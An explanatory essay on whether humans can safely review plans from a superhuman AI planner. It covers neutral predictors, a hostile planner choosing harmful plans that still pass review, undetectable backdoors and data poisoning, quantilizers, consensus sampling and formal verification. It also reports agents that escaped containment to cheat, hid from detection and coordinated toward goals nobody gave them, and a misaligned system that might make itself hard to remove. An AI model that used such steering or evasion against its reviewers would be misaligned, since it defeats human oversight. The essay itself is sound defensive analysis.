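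Later work at LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, requires only part of the system to be neutral. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a generator that can propose anything, even misleading or self-serving arguments, and a neutral estimator that judges its proposals. To keep the estimator neutral, developers would never let its training depend on the effects of its predictions, a property they call *consequence invariance*. The estimator would learn only from how well it explained a fixed set of data. A forecaster rewarded for its accuracy over many years, by contrast, might learn to give forecasts that make the world more predictable.

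Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this into a theorem. They suppose that a filter withholds any answer that the predictor itself rates as too likely to cause some specified harm. A predictor is dangerous if using it would still raise the risk of that harm beyond a chosen limit. They prove that

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

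They group randomly initialised predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and define R as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply a group's share of dangerous predictors. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects, and R to be tiny because the harms they consider usually require many coordinated mistakes.

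In their example, the predictor monitors a mental-health chatbot. To cause the harm, it has to misjudge 100 crucial turns of conversation for each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The figure depends heavily on the mistakes being independent, which Bengio and colleagues assume only for illustration, not in the theorem. If the mistakes instead have a common cause, such as failing to recognise one manipulative tactic, so that any predictor that makes one makes them all, the share is back to one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute R or C, and that searching for dangerous predictors could show that R is too large but could not by itself show that it is small.

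The guarantee also excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. This is a serious gap for a reviewer of superhuman plans. A chatbot's guardrail makes thousands of judgments, but the reviewers of a pivotal act may need to make only one, about one string of DNA, and an honest mistake in that judgment could be enough to cause the harm.

Scientist AI is also unfinished. LawZero launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that the work was still under way. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, says Bengio now believes developers can turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be that sound in practice, or that it will arrive in time to matter.

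The AI systems already in use do not fit well with the idea of a planner that has no goals of its own. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together towards goals nobody had given them. A developer who needed a superhuman plan soon would probably have to get it from a successor to these systems.

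### Trusting the search

Bengio's team argues that few predictors would steer the world if training ignored their effects on it, and Bensinger argues that few of the plans that succeed at something very hard are safe. These claims are compatible, because one is about predictors and the other is about plans. A neutral predictor might be safe to consult about the weather. But if somebody uses it to rank a million plans by their chance of success, the ranking selects for effects on the world, and Bensinger's worry applies to the plans at the top.

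People could also have the predictor screen the plans for harm. Suppose it wrongly clears only one harmful plan in 10,000. If nearly all of the million plans are harmful, about 100 will get through, and some of them may rank above every safe plan. The search could then select a harmful plan because of the predictor's mistakes, even though the predictor has no wish to hide anything.

The same thing could happen to the homeowner. Suppose a program replaces the engineer and looks for the cheapest design that satisfies the building code. The program is not trying to cheat anyone. But if the code omits the weight of snow on the roof, the program will tend to choose a roof that cannot bear it, because extra strength costs money and does not improve the design's score.

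So the argument still holds if the planner has no goals, but its third premise has to change. The options the search covers and the way it scores them determine which plan the reviewers see. Reviewers who can't follow the plan are then trusting the search and the training that produced it.

This kind of trust may be easier to justify. A hostile planner looks for whatever its reviewers will miss. A search without goals does so only if its score rewards passing review, as it would if developers trained it on human approval. Developers can leave approval out of the score, so that review remains an independent test. They can also read the scoring rule, but no one can read a planner's motives. With a neural network, though, the rule developers used in training may differ from what the network learned to look for, and they would need evidence that the two still agree on plans too complicated for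 anyone to check.

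## How much can a planner steer by choosing among plans that pass review?

A planner chooses which plan its reviewers see, whether it has aims of its own or only a score to maximise. Suppose the homeowner's engineer has a brother who makes windows. Thousands of designs would satisfy both the homeowner and the building code, and a few need a size of window that only the brother sells. The engineer can propose one of these without lying or breaking a rule. *Residual steering power* is the influence a planner keeps by choosing among the plans that would pass review.

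### Counting the plans

An invented example shows how large this influence can be. A planner has settled everything about a plan except forty details, each with two options, which leaves 2⁴⁰ candidate plans, or about a trillion. All of them would do the job people asked for, but one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, would also serve a hidden and harmful aim of the planner's.

The reviewers pass only one plan in 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, but nothing they check has any connection with the hidden aim. So 2²⁵ plans would pass, about 34 million, and on average 32 of those serve the hidden aim:

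2⁴⁰ × 2⁻¹⁵ × 2⁻²⁰ = 2⁵ = 32.

A passing plan drawn at random would serve the hidden aim about one time in a million, the same as if there had been no review. But the planner can choose to propose one of the 32 passing plans that serve that aim, and the reviewers will approve it.

A single thorough check for the harmful property would have removed all 32 plans, even if the reviewers checked nothing else. A check that caught only 31 would cut the chance of randomly drawing a harmful plan by 97%, but the planner could still choose the one that remained.

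Reviewers could also leave the planner less choice by being stricter about everything. If they passed only one plan in 2²⁵, about 33,000 plans would get through, and the chance that even one served the hidden aim would be about 3%. A planner with a hidden aim would usually have to abandon it, while an honest planner could propose any of the 33,000. Such strictness is hard to achieve with real plans, which have far more than forty details that could go either way. Each extra detail doubles the number of candidates, which cancels out a check that rejects half of them.

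The planner's power also depends on how well it can search. Only one candidate in 2³⁵ both passes the review and serves the hidden aim, so a planner that picked candidates at random would try about 34 billion before finding one. A planner that understood the reviewers' standards could search far more efficiently. Keeping some checks secret can therefore help reviewers, at least against a planner that cannot guess them.

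### What happens after reviewers block a plan

According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reviewers look for features that good plans usually have, such as a low cost or a clear explanation. A planner that searches for those features will find plans that have them but are not good.

A reader of Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) gave the example of schools that pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teaching to the test raises scores but reduces how much pupils learn. The reader suggested using a pass mark instead. Good teachers who care about learning could expect to pass without teaching to the test, so only bad teachers would do it. Reviewers who only approve or reject plans are already using a pass mark. This gives an honest planner little reason to tailor its plans to the reviewers, but it doesn't reduce a hostile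 planner's reason to do so.

Suppose the reviewers discover what is wrong with one of the 32 plans and ban it. The planner then picks the best remaining plan, which will probably resemble the banned one, because similar plans are likely to share whatever made it attractive. AI safety researchers call this the *nearest unblocked strategy*. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes the replacement as "very similar in form, and maybe just as dangerous". For example, if an AI system told to make people happy gives them heroin, its designers can forbid heroin, but the system may then choose another drug with much the same effect.

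Bans work well where people can list all the alternatives. Someone who forbids a program from playing the centre square in noughts and crosses can check that none of the other eight squares would serve the same purpose. Nobody can check every substance that might act like heroin, let alone every plan that might have the same effect as a banned one.

*Tools versus agents* points out that almost any plan would go better with a superintelligent AI system overseeing it. A planner that ranks plans by their chance of success will therefore favour ones that keep bringing people back to it for advice, even if it has no wish for influence. If reviewers ban plans that put the planner in charge, the next best plan may be one where the people in charge ask the planner what to do.

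Developers already face a version of this problem when they screen training data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that an AI system allowed to practise against a safety screen could write training data that passed the screen and still made another model misaligned.

### Flaws that no inspection can find

The reviewers in the counting example failed because they checked the wrong things, but cryptographers have shown that some flaws would escape them whatever they checked. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a *classifier*, here a program that decides which loan applications to approve. The bank can test the classifier on a sample of applications and confirm that it is accurate. But the company may have planted a *backdoor*, which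 lets anyone with a secret key reverse a decision by altering the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount. The company could sell this service to applicants.

Let a be the probability that an inspection passes an honestly trained classifier, and b the probability that it passes one with a backdoor. The theorem states that, for every inspection that runs in a feasible amount of time,

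|a − b| is negligible.

"Feasible" here means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size, and "negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one over any such power. The result holds even if the inspector has the classifier's complete description, its training data, and the random numbers used in training. By the earlier odds calculation, a classifier that passes inspection is almost exactly as likely to have a backdoor as it was before.

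The theorem assumes that the company trains the classifier with a method called random Fourier features and chooses the method's random numbers dishonestly. It also assumes that no one can feasibly solve a mathematical problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, or regular grids of points. Replacing the bank's staff with a far more intelligent inspector would not help unless the inspector could solve such problems. A second construction can put a backdoor in any classifier and assumes only that digital signatures are secure, but it hides the backdoor only from inspectors who can run the classifier but not look inside it.

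For these classifiers, then, review does pass bad products as often as good ones. The theorem doesn't imply that most harmful plans contain flaws of this kind, and reviewers could refuse any plan that might, as an investor could refuse a derivative in which the seller may have hidden bad assets. But they would then have to give up many of a superhuman planner's plans, since those would probably depend on trained models. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) reports a related limit on filters that screen a language model's prompts and answers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter can reliably catch some of the harmful ones.

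Attackers often plant backdoors by adding training examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour they want. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the danger by proving that a backdoor planted only through the labels on such examples cannot have cryptographic protection. The attacker can install the backdoor only if training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, and in that case a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. In experiments on four language models, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the trigger depended on a simple secret, and both stayed at chance when the secret was too complicated to learn.

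The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which Kaneko's proof does not supply. The proof also doesn't contradict the theorem about classifiers, where the dishonest company tampers with random numbers and doesn't change the data. A planner that writes a program, or sets the numbers inside a neural network directly, isn't limited to labels either.

### Removing a flaw without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces methods for removing backdoors that nobody can detect, and compares this to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. Its definition of a backdoor is very broad and covers an attacker choosing, for its own reasons, among the many models that would pass a test of average accuracy. That choice gives the attacker residual steering power over a model instead of a plan. The methods replace the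 attacker's pick with a model, or an answer, that the attacker had almost no part in choosing.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts but gets about 15% of its sums wrong, scattered at random. Suppose it keeps only the last two digits of each result, and a user wants to know 27 + 45. Instead of asking directly, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 27 + 60 and 45 − 60. The program returns 87 and 85 (since −15 and 85 differ by a hundred). The user then asks for 87 + 85 and gets 72, the correct answer. Each of the three sums has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. By repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer, the user can make an error very unlikely, even if the program gets 27 + 45 wrong when asked directly.

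A real attacker would choose which answers to corrupt. Goldwasser and Shafer's team defend against this when the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. To find the answer for one input, they query the model at two other points on a line with it and extrapolate. Each of the two points, taken alone, is a typical random input, and a model that passed the accuracy test must be right about nearly all of those. In the basic version of the method, the attacker can still choose where the answer falls within a narrow margin of error.

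The method depends on knowing that the correct answers follow a simple pattern. This assumption is easier to defend because it concerns the world rather than the attacker, but Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no such method works for every possible pattern. Reviewers could perhaps use the method on part of a plan, such as a program that makes thousands of routine predictions. But a pivotal act happens only once, so reviewers have no ordinary cases from which to work out what an honest version would have done. They could reword the whole plan to destroy any coded message in its phrasing, but that wouldn't change what the steps do.

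The company plants the backdoor by choosing numbers that are supposed to be random, so the bank could also guard against it by supplying those numbers itself and demanding proof that the company used them. This works if the bank is paying only for computing power. If the bank also needs the company's expertise, the company has other choices to make, and the bank can't make all of them itself.

### Taking the choice away from the planner

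In the counting example, a random draw from the passing plans would almost never pick a harmful one, but somebody has to produce the plans first. If reviewers ask the planner for 32 plans and pick one at random, the planner can submit the 32 that serve its hidden aim. The random draw protects the reviewers only if the planner has no control over which plans are included. It also doesn't help if harm is common among plans that work, as Bensinger expects for very ambitious tasks.

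People could ask several planners instead. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method that needs some of them to be safe but does not need anyone to know which. It relies on being able to compute how likely a generative model was to produce a given output. In one example, three models each draw a horse running through a meadow, and one picture secretly encodes a credit card number. Nobody can tell which by looking, but the model that made that picture was much more likely to produce it than the other two were, because it was aiming for that picture in particular.

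The method takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe. It picks a model at random, draws one output from it, and asks every model for the probability of that output. It then accepts the output with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If the algorithm rejects the output, it tries again, and after R failed rounds it returns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, however the other models behave.

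Suppose three planners propose plans in the counting example. Two are honest and pick at random from the 34 million plans that pass, while the third is hostile and always picks one of the 32 harmful ones. If people chose one of the three planners at random, they would get a harmful plan a third of the time. With s = 2, the method accepts a plan from the hostile planner only about three times in a million, because the honest planners were very unlikely to produce that plan. With ten rounds, a harmful plan gets through about once in 500,000 attempts, and the method returns no plan about once in a thousand.

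These figures are optimistic because the two honest planners have identical habits. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the outputs of even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the method would nearly always return nothing. The problem is worse for a superhuman plan, which perhaps only one planner could have found. The method would reject such a plan, and they accept this because "a lone “genius” model could also be the malicious one". They cite a random-number generator that the American standards agency approved and that turned out, years later, to contain a deliberate backdoor. The method also fails if too many planners share the same harmful aim. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by identifying models that are unsafe for a particular task and excluding them from the decision, but people would still need enough safe planners.

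Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a compromise between drawing plans at random and letting a planner pick its favourite. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her paper, which she wrote for a 2016 workshop. A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution, such as the actions that a person might take, each weighted by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by how well it expects them to turn out, and then picks at random from the top share q, following the same weights. If q is 1%, it picks from the best hundredth. Taylor proved that

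expected cost of the quantilizer's action ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of an action from the base distribution.

Picking only from the top 1% of actions makes each of them a hundred times as likely as before and rules out the rest. Expected harm can therefore rise to at most a hundred times its previous level. This bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds that nobody thought to mention. Taylor also showed that no other method with this guarantee does better at the stated goal.

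The guarantee holds even if a hostile planner ranks the plans. Suppose the base distribution is a random draw from the 34 million passing plans. At worst, the planner can put all 32 harmful plans in the top 1%, which contains about 336,000 plans. The chance of drawing a harmful plan from that group is then about one in 10,000. This is a hundred times worse than drawing from all the passing plans, but far better than letting the planner choose.

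However, if only one passing plan in a million is good enough to end the acute risk period, q has to be about one in a million too. The top share would then contain 32 plans, and a hostile planner could fill it with the harmful ones. The bound still holds, but it allows a harmful plan every time. So a quantilizer is safest when good plans are much more common in the base distribution than harmful ones. This is unlikely if the base distribution consists of plans that people would make, because MIRI's view of pivotal acts implies that people would almost never make a good enough plan. Carey thought it was an open question whether any pivotal task could suit a quantilizer. *Quantilization*, an entry in an online reference work, describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

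Carey also considered actions whose unforeseen effects can be enormously good as well as enormously bad. The two may roughly cancel out across everything people ordinarily do. A quantilizer picks from only part of that range, so it might keep most of the bad effects and lose the good ones that offset them. In the worst case the loss is unlimited, and the only safe policy is to copy the base distribution exactly, which does no better than people already do.

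Quantilizers also do badly when they make many decisions in a row. If a quantilizer chooses a whole plan from the top 10%, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was originally. But if it chooses each of six steps separately from the top 10%, a particular combination of steps can become a million times as likely. A harm that depends on the whole combination could go from very rare to almost certain. Approving one experiment at a time made Soares's tree of experiments easier to check, but having a quantilizer choose the experiments one at a time would weaken the tenfold limit.

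## Can reviewers check limits on a plan without understanding how it works?

A quantilizer weakens a planner by taking away some of its choice. Reviewers can also leave the choice with the planner but make sure that none of its options causes a particular harm, as the homeowner could by approving only a detached garage.

An *invariant* is a property that holds at every step of a process, whatever else the process does. Suppose a factory lets an AI system control the flow of liquid into a tank, which must never hold more than 100 units. The engineers do not know how the system decides when to add liquid. But the only inlet pipe delivers at most 5 units per step, and they have fitted a gate that shuts the pipe whenever the tank holds more than 95.

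Write x for the level now and x′ for the level one step later, and suppose that x is at most 100.

- If x ≤ 95, the controller can add at most 5, so x′ ≤ 95 + 5 = 100.
- If x > 95, the gate is shut, so x′ ≤ x ≤ 100.

Either way, the next level is at most 100, and the same reasoning applies to the step after that. So if the tank starts with no more than 100 units, the level never exceeds 100. This proof by induction makes no assumption about the controller's aims or intelligence. If the engineers learned that the controller wanted to flood the factory, they would be just as confident in the limit.

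Without the gate, the limit of 5 units per step would not keep the tank from passing 100, because a controller that started with an empty tank could pass it on the twenty-first step. Reviewers who approve a long series of small changes face the same problem, so they need a limit on the running total as well as on each change.

The proof doesn't cover what the liquid is, so the tank might hold 100 units of something explosive. It also doesn't rule out the controller leaving the tank empty when the factory needs it full. And it relies on facts about the equipment. If the gauge is one step behind, it can show 95 when the tank already holds 100, and the controller can then add 5 more. Engineers who know about the delay can restore the guarantee by shutting the gate at 90 instead. If they don't know about it, the proof is still valid, but its assumptions don't match their tank.

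Staying at or below 100 units is a *necessary condition*, which means that every acceptable plan must satisfy it, but satisfying it doesn't make a plan acceptable. Reviewers can therefore reject any plan that breaks it without losing an acceptable one. The gate is stricter, because it also blocks a single unit at 97, which would have done no harm. Kolly and Segerie give another example of a deliberately strict limit in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*. People who know nothing about music can protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. They will miss some louder sounds that would have been harmless, but they don't have to work out which ones.

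### Programs and answers that carry their own evidence

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula described *proof-carrying code*, a way to run a program without trusting its supplier. The user publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may write only to its own 100 slots of memory. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The user's computer works out from the program what the proof must establish, and a small checker then tests the proof step by step.

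If the program writes to memory in a loop, the supplier has to provide an invariant, such as that the slot number always lies between 1 and 100. Finding the right invariant may take ingenuity, but checking that no pass through the loop can break it is routine. If someone tampers with the program on the way, the altered version will either fail the check or still obey the policy.

A *certifying algorithm* supplies evidence for a single answer instead of for everything a program might do. Suppose a program reports that 21 is the largest whole number that divides both 1,071 and 462. A user can easily confirm that 21 divides them both, but not that no larger number does. A certifying program would also return the numbers −3 and 7, because

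−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the left side of this equation, so it must divide 21 and can't be larger than 21. The user has verified the answer without knowing how the program found it, and the program could be wrong about every other pair of numbers.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann proposes the same division of labour for machines controlled by neural networks. One kind of certificate, a Lyapunov function, gives every state of a machine a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number falls whenever the machine is outside its resting state, the machine must settle there, and a checker can confirm this without predicting the machine's path. When nobody can write such a function by hand, developers may be able to train a neural network to find one. People then need to rely only on the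 checker, not on the network that found the function.

### Proofs too long for anyone to read

Mathematicians now use this method on proofs that no person could check line by line. A program called Lean tests every logical step of a proof, including the ones that a human author would skip as obvious. Claude took about eleven days in August 2026 to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that Lean could check, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. It proved 30,300 smaller theorems along the way, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. The result is 13 million lines long, according to Udinmwen's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026). Someone who read one line per second without sleeping would need about five months to finish it. But a reviewer only has to read the statement of the theorem, which is that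 no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

The *invariant subspace problem* is more complicated to state. It concerns operators, which are rules for moving every point in a space. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear operator preserves some direction, and the line in that direction is an invariant subspace. For decades mathematicians wondered whether something similar holds in a Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published Claude's proof that it does not. Claude constructed an operator whose only closed invariant subspaces are the point zero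 and the whole space.

Four days later, *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) described an independent check. The auditors rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three checkers, written in three programming languages. To test whether a checker would reject a faulty proof, they also gave one a copy with a necessary axiom missing, and it rejected the copy.

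The auditors then had to check that Claude had proved the right statement. Mathematicians had found similar operators in the 1980s, but on Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles may not be defined. So the auditors expanded every definition in the formal statement to confirm that it concerned Hilbert spaces. They also removed the word "closed", which makes the statement false, and confirmed that Lean no longer accepted the proof.

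Small omissions from a statement can matter a lot. Google DeepMind's *Invariant Subspace Problem*, another formal version of the question, requires the space to have at least two dimensions. In a one-dimensional space, the only subspaces are the point zero and the whole line, so any operator would count as a counterexample. If people forgot the two-dimension requirement, an AI system could give them a short, valid but worthless proof.

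Anyone who accepts the theorem without following the proof still relies on the checkers, the statement and the definitions behind it. Two preprints from 2023 had argued against the theorem's conclusion, and one was by Per Enflo, who had constructed one of the Banach-space examples. Go Check Yourself concludes that those preprints are wrong unless there is a fault in Lean or its library of definitions. People can look for such a fault without considering Claude's motives, so they are verifying the theorem rather than trusting its author.

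This kind of checker is also harder to fool than a set of tests. David Dalrymple (davidad) points out in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a proof has to cover every case, whereas an AI system can learn to pass only the test cases.

### From software to plans in the world

A program runs on a machine that people designed, but a plan to end the acute risk period would affect almost everything outside that machine. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three things that a guarantee about the wider world would require. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it fails to, and both assume that the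 world model is right. In the tank example, the world model is the set of facts about the pipe and the gate, the specification is the limit of 100 units, and the proof by induction is the verifier's output.

They want this because testing cannot rule out failures that nobody triggered. They note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also want the world model to be cautious where possible, by allowing for more outcomes than could really happen. The proof about the tank does this by assuming that the controller might add the full 5 units at every step.

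*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an earlier proposal by davidad, explicitly aims to end the acute risk period. Its world model would cover the relevant science, and people would have to understand the model as well as they understand existing science. The specification would be a set of measurable features of the future, chosen so that keeping them all near zero makes an existential catastrophe very unlikely. A model-checking algorithm would then prove limits on the AI system's performance. Other AI systems could speed up the algorithm but could not affect whether its results were correct.

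Scientists are unsure about much of what such a model must contain, so davidad would use a range of models and require a plan to be safe in all of them. One reader illustrated this with a plan to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, with no other large-scale effect. The hope is that if a hostile AI system had hidden something in the plan, at least one model would represent it and the plan would fail the check. Too narrow a range may leave out what the AI hid, while too wide a range will include disasters that no plan could prevent, so no plan will pass. The reader thought that finding a range between these extremes was most of the difficulty, and that researchers should be able to demonstrate one in a toy example first.

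This proposal grew into Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the programme's budget as £59 million. The theory teams are designing languages for world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the certificates as efficiently checkable arguments that a controller, combined with a world model, meets its specification.

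The programme has narrowed its aims since davidad started it. According to Ammann, who took over as director, the original plan from early 2024 was to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries. This was meant to build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". But AI improved faster than expected, and international agreement came to look less likely. In late 2025 ARIA dropped a plan to develop specialised AI systems because it expected ordinary ones to gain the same skills soon. It later cancelled a second round of demonstrations on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. By December 2026 ARIA was backing eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices, is secure. The programme is due to finish at the end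 of 2027.

Software is a sensible place to start. Ammann cites an American programme in which formally verified components, such as the core of an operating system, held up under sustained attack on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. The main obstacle has been that proofs take more effort as systems grow, but AI might greatly reduce that effort. In one of the earlier projects, which was closer to planning, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. A plan to stop every dangerous AI project would need a model of governments and rival developers, who would change their behaviour once they learned of the plan. ARIA narrowed the programme, but not because it had tried to build such a model and failed, so the larger idea is still untested.

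### When the model or the specification leaves something out

The delayed gauge shows how a valid proof can reach a false conclusion when the world model contains an error. A superhuman planner might find such errors, because it may know facts that the model's builders do not. Kolly and Segerie add that it is unclear how much of the living world and human civilisation the model would have to include.

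One reply is that the model does not need to cover everything. Kolly and Segerie expect a plan that passes the check to avoid risky physics experiments, so the model could leave out the physics needed to predict their results. This works only if the model covers which experiments are risky. Ammann also wants monitors to compare events with the model's predictions and raise an alarm if they diverge. Monitoring would have caught the delayed gauge, but it helps less when the harm is done before anyone can respond.

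Davidad expected that if any of his assumptions were false, people would find out before using the system, and the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is plausible for the assumption that a proof can be found, because people would notice that they didn't have one. It is less plausible for the assumption that the world model includes every important fact, because a proof would look equally convincing if the model left one out.

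The specification can also omit a harm, as the engineers' limit on the tank omits the nature of the liquid. A limit is a targeted check, so it avoids the weakness of an untargeted review, in which a planner can pick one of the few harmful plans that pass. But the planner still has residual steering power over everything the specification does not mention. Ammann acknowledges that as machines do more of the checking, more depends on the specifications and assumptions that people have to review.

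Davidad proposes specifying much less than everything people value. He looks for a property, Q, that conservatively implies limits on some of the worst outcomes and a minimum of good ones. For example, Q might require that everyone keep enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. He compares Q to the law, which has greatly reduced some definite harms without describing a good life. According to Kolly and Segerie, he hopes to find conditions that would keep people safe for only a few weeks, until they had a better solution. Kolly and Segerie point out that relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky.

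People would still have to recognise a good Q, and davidad considers whether they can, given how badly they judge formal statements even a few hundred lines long. He replies that the best specifications may be surprisingly short, and that every one of the several billion lines of Google's code has been reviewed by at least three people. But Google can fix a mistake after its software fails, while a mistake in the specification for a pivotal act may be impossible to fix afterwards.

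Another objection comes from *Rice's theorem*, which states that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs do, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. To see why, suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program will ever open a certain valve. Given any program with no access to the valve, we could write a new one that runs the old program and then opens the valve. The new program would open the valve only if the old one eventually stops, so the procedure could tell whether any given program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

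But reviewers don't have to judge every program correctly. They can reject any that arrives without a proof, as Christiano suggested, though this means rejecting some safe ones. They can also check that a system is built in a way that ensures the behaviour they want. The engineers may have no way to tell whether a given controller would ever try to overfill the tank, but they only have to confirm that the gate works and that all the liquid passes through it.

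Reviewers might protect themselves from Soares's string of DNA in the same way. They could require the protein factory to depend on a chemical that exists only in the laboratory, so that the factory would stop working if it escaped. They would not need to know everything the factory could make, but they would need a good model of the chemistry to be sure that any hidden second function also depended on the chemical.

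### Budgets, reversals and stages

Some limits don't require a formal proof. A *budget* caps what a plan can use, such as money, electricity or time. Capital limits in banking work similarly. Kolly and Segerie describe time limits that davidad would build into AI training, with rewards that turn negative if a system runs too long. They also mention confining each system to one place or one kind of task.

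A spending limit restricts harm only if more harmful actions cost more. The dishonest customer with the £200 bank card might spend £5 on matches and burn down a warehouse. In the scenario from *AGI Ruin*, the AI system's most dangerous step is to email some DNA sequences, which costs almost nothing. A rule against ordering proteins would protect reviewers of that plan better than a spending limit would.

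*Reversibility* protects people if they notice the harm and can still undo it. A factory that keeps its old controller can switch back to it when the new one causes problems, but it cannot recover liquid that has already poured into a river. Davidad's plan would let people delete the AI system's overall strategy and start again. Kolly and Segerie consider this useful for malfunctions rather than misalignment. A misaligned system would have a reason to make itself hard to remove, perhaps by becoming necessary to other things people rely on.

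In a *staged release*, people try a plan on a small scale and expand it only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a new treatment will eventually reach a million people, and doctors first give it to 1,000. If it seriously harms one person in 500, the doctors have an 86% chance of seeing at least one case in this first stage. If it harms one in 50,000, the chance is only 2%, and a full release would then harm about 20 people. So the first stage is likely to reveal the flaws that would hurt the most people, provided the harm appears before the doctors decide whether to continue.

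A hostile planner could avoid detection by choosing a harm that takes years to appear or that occurs only after nearly everyone has had the treatment. A pivotal act may also be impossible to carry out in stages, because rival developers who saw somebody burn the first few GPUs would hide or defend the rest.

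## Do AI reviewers remove the need for trust?

Limits on a plan protect people only from harms that somebody thought to limit. Reviewers still have to judge the rest of the plan, and if they can't follow it, they could ask another AI system to review it. A homeowner who can't judge an engineer's drawings might hire a second engineer to check them. But the homeowner can't judge the second engineer's work either, and hiring a third would only postpone the problem. Reviewers who rely on an AI system face the same problem, called the *trust regress*, because they must then justify their trust in that system.

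The regress might end in three ways. The assistant might be too weak to deceive anyone, people might set AI systems against each other in a contest that the honest one wins, or the planner might supply a proof that holds regardless of who wrote it.

Developers might trust an older, simpler model because they have used it for years and doubt that it could carry out an elaborate deception. Such a model could help with a plan that is hard to check only because it is long, since it can read a million familiar steps without getting tired. It would be little help with Soares's string of DNA, because it can't work out the chemistry either. A weak model is more useful as a judge of stronger systems, and computer scientists have shown that a weak judge can sometimes check a far stronger system.

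### Questioning a prover that may be lying

In an *interactive proof*, a weak verifier questions a much more powerful prover that it does not trust. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. They repeat this twenty times. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would get all twenty answers right about once in a million attempts. So if every answer is right, the man can become confident that the balls differ without seeing the difference or trusting his friend.

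A verifier can check enormous calculations in a similar way. Suppose a prover claims to have added up the values of a formula for every setting of some switches. With two switches, x and y, each set to 0 or 1, the formula might be

g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y + 3xy.

Its four values are 1, 2, 3 and 7, so the true total is 13. To check this, the verifier asks for the total over both settings of y, written as a formula in x. An honest prover answers 3 + 7x, which gives 3 when x is 0 and 10 when x is 1, adding up to 13. The verifier then picks a random number for x, say 5, and the prover's formula gives 38. The verifier computes g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 11 + 27 and also gets 38.

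A prover who claimed the total was 14 would have to give a false formula, such as 3 + 8x. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks x at random from a million numbers, the false formula has at most a one-in-a-million chance of giving the right value. Forty switches have about a trillion settings, but the conversation takes only forty rounds, each of which removes one switch. At the end, the verifier calculates a single value of the formula.

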